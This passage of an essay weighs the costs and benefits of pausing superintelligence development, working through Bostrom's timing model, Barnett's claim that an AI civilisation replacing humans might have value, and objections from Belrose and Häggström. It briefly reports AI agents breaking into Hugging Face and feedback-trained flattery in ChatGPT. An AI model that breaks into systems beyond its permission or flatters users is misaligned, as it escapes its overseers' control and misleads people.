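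Bostrom's model weights the quality of life before and after launch, so it could account for some of the harm, but the effect would be small. Even if corrupted values made each later year only a tenth as good as a year today, launching immediately would still increase total well-being at any extinction risk below 71 per cent, because people would live so much longer. People with corrupted values might also be perfectly happy while animals, conscious machines or later generations suffered from their mistakes, and the calculation includes none of these victims. Bostrom leaves out conscious machines along with other considerations that he calls "arcane", although he thinks they are important.

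A commenter raised a worse possibility, that whoever controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a successful launch led to 1,400 good years and a failed one to 1,400 equally bad years, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

The model can also be applied to the case where people alive today consider moral failure as bad as death. If the risk of failure starts at one half and halves every decade, as in Dai's example of a single problem, the best wait is about ten years. If people must solve four such problems, all independent, it is about 26 years. So even someone who cares only about existing people could support a pause of decades, if there are that many problems and failing at any of them is as bad as death. But many people would presumably rather live a long time with somewhat worse values than die.

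### Counting future people

Bostrom left the impersonal calculation for another paper, which he says he may never write. In 2003 he argued that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk.

The following calculation illustrates that view, using invented numbers. It borrows f<sup>4</sup>, the chance of solving four problems, from the debate between Dai and MacAskill. The future has value only if people solve all four and civilisation survives the wait, and other dangers destroy civilisation at a constant rate b:

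value = f(t)<sup>4</sup> × e<sup>−bt</sup>.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of solving the problems grows at a percentage rate higher than b. Individual deaths during the wait do not affect the result.

| Problems to solve | Background risk per year | Best wait | Chance of success with no wait | Chance of success with the best wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1% | 20 years | 50% | 72% |
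| One | 0.1% | 51 years | 50% | 94% |
| Four | 1% | 38 years | 6% | 59% |
| Four | 0.1% | 71 years | 6% | 92% |

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century is about 0.18 per cent a year, which would make the best wait for four problems about 63 years. However, his estimate includes the danger from AI, which a pause should reduce. The speed of progress matters even more than the background risk. The table assumes that the remaining chance of failure halves every decade. If it halved every year instead, the best wait for four problems at 1 per cent risk would be about seven years.

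At today's death rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during a 38-year wait and 4.4 billion during a 71-year one. The impersonal calculation leaves out these deaths, just as Bostrom's leaves out everyone who might live later. Most people care about both groups. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter calculated how long the waits would be if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. For a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about another 1,000 years. Every wait in Bostrom's table was then at least four years. His case for speed therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight.

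In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. His critic agreed, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

### Would an AI civilisation be worth nothing?

The impersonal calculation treats every failed future as worthless. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has questioned a similar assumption behind the usual argument for delay. That argument holds that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any loss to people alive now. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own, and their lives might be worth living.

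A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no reason to prefer human descendants just because they are human. Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delay rests partly on a preference for the human species. He argues that people who care about actual humans instead should remember that delay deprives those humans of medical progress. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent should want AI sooner for their own sake.

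Critics answered that AI systems would probably not care about what people value, and that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparably good. He replied that nobody had shown it would be worse, so people should suspend judgement. It is reasonable to suspend judgement about which civilisation would be better, but that doesn't justify treating replacement as harmless, since a civilisation of unconscious machines would have no well-being.

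Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could support delay if haste would lead to immense suffering. Moral arguments for a pause often appeal to such suffering, for example the risk that people with bad values would mistreat billions of conscious machines. His argument is therefore weaker against these arguments than against those based only on human survival.

In this model, the best length of wait depends heavily on how much a failed future would be worth. If it were worth half as much as a successful one, the best wait for four problems at 1 per cent background risk would fall from 38 years to about 27. If it were worth more than about 70 per cent as much, it would be best not to wait at all.

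### How pauses could do harm

All these calculations assume that people can get exactly the delay they choose. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. If it exempts national security, development could move into secret military programmes. Researchers might also keep improving chips and algorithms, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. The pause might never end, and a long one would need a powerful authority to enforce it, which could push the world towards totalitarianism.

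A commenter objected that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a good agreement would also cover chips and algorithms. That is true, but nobody who campaigns for a pause can be sure of getting a good one, so anyone deciding whether to support a pause should consider the chance of a bad one.

Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. But such leads last only months. A pause of several decades would need governments and probably an international ban, which he considers the type most likely to become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. Under the model's rule, launching becomes the best choice once the current risk has fallen far enough. One commenter thought the rule would instead have each year's population wait another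 few years.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, raised some of the same objections in 2023. She argued that safety researchers learn mainly by working with capable models, and that during a pause they would return to theories nobody could test. Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose system to study, and she thought their work had achieved very little. She also expected that a pause supported by too few countries would push development elsewhere, and that lifting a temporary pause could lead to a dangerously sudden advance.

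Her point about real systems has held up fairly well, since OpenAI used real agents to find weaknesses during its September 2026 pause. Her optimism about existing training methods has held up less well. She cited training on human feedback as an example of great progress, but a form of it later seems to have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. As she expected, there has been no global pause, only brief ones at individual companies.

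Belrose put the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent, and the existential risk from failures of technical alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent. She thought an ordinary treaty was possible but that a working pause would very likely need global government. A critic replied that international inspections have mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government.

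Her estimate can be tested against the impersonal calculation. Suppose a pause of any length has a 35 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, counted as worth nothing, and the background risk is 1 per cent a year. If there is one problem to solve, even the best pause would lower the chance of a good future from 50 to 47 per cent, so it would be better not to pause. If there are four, the best pause would raise the chance from 6 to 38 per cent. People who agree about the danger of tyranny could therefore disagree about pausing because they disagree about how many problems have to be solved first.

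### Prolonging and entrenching present wrongs

Bostrom's list of 14 harms omits the possibility that a pause could preserve moral errors people are already making. If Williams is right, this could be one of the greatest harms of a pause. At the rate he gives, the United States would slaughter about 3.8 billion pigs during a 38-year pause, which by his illustrative weighting is equivalent to killing 38 million people. Without the pause, AI might have prevented much of this slaughter by helping people recognise that it was wrong or by making cheap meat without animals.

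But AI could also make the same wrong permanent. A government that launched superintelligence with today's attitudes to animals might build them into laws and institutions that nobody could later change. The slaughter could then continue for as long as civilisation lasted, and a 38-year delay would be well worth accepting to avoid that. The comparison depends on whether AI is more likely to correct moral errors or to spread them.

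A pause could also entrench errors, not just prolong them. The officials enforcing it would control what people may build, and they might use that power to protect their own values. Existing assistants could keep repeating present opinions to a whole generation. If each year of the pause added a 1 per cent chance of making a present error permanent, this would act like extra background risk in the impersonal calculation and shorten the best wait for four problems from 38 years to 29.

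Someone worried about this should want a pause that protects open moral debate and expires unless people renew it. Such a pause would also make the permanent ban that Bostrom fears less likely.

### Who would have to agree

Bostrom says he is merely exploring the person-affecting view, which the mathematician Olle Häggström calls a kind of deniability clause in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the analysis of future generations for later, because policymakers might act on what he has published. Bostrom does write that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, but he also condenses them into a slogan about moving quickly, which readers are likely to remember.

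Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. When everyone's life is at stake, he considers it unacceptably paternalistic to act on the view that people are confused about their own interests. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want faster cures for their grandparents. Häggström points out that this leaves out people's hopes for generations not yet born.

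His remedy is to require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, because requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. When another critic made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks.

A pause also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to it. If a majority voted to wait 38 years, most people now over 70, a small minority of voters, would die before the launch. Häggström's principle could still treat a launch and a pause differently, because a failed launch would kill everyone, including those who voted against it, while a pause leaves people facing the deaths they already expected. That distinction will matter less to someone with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might have cured.
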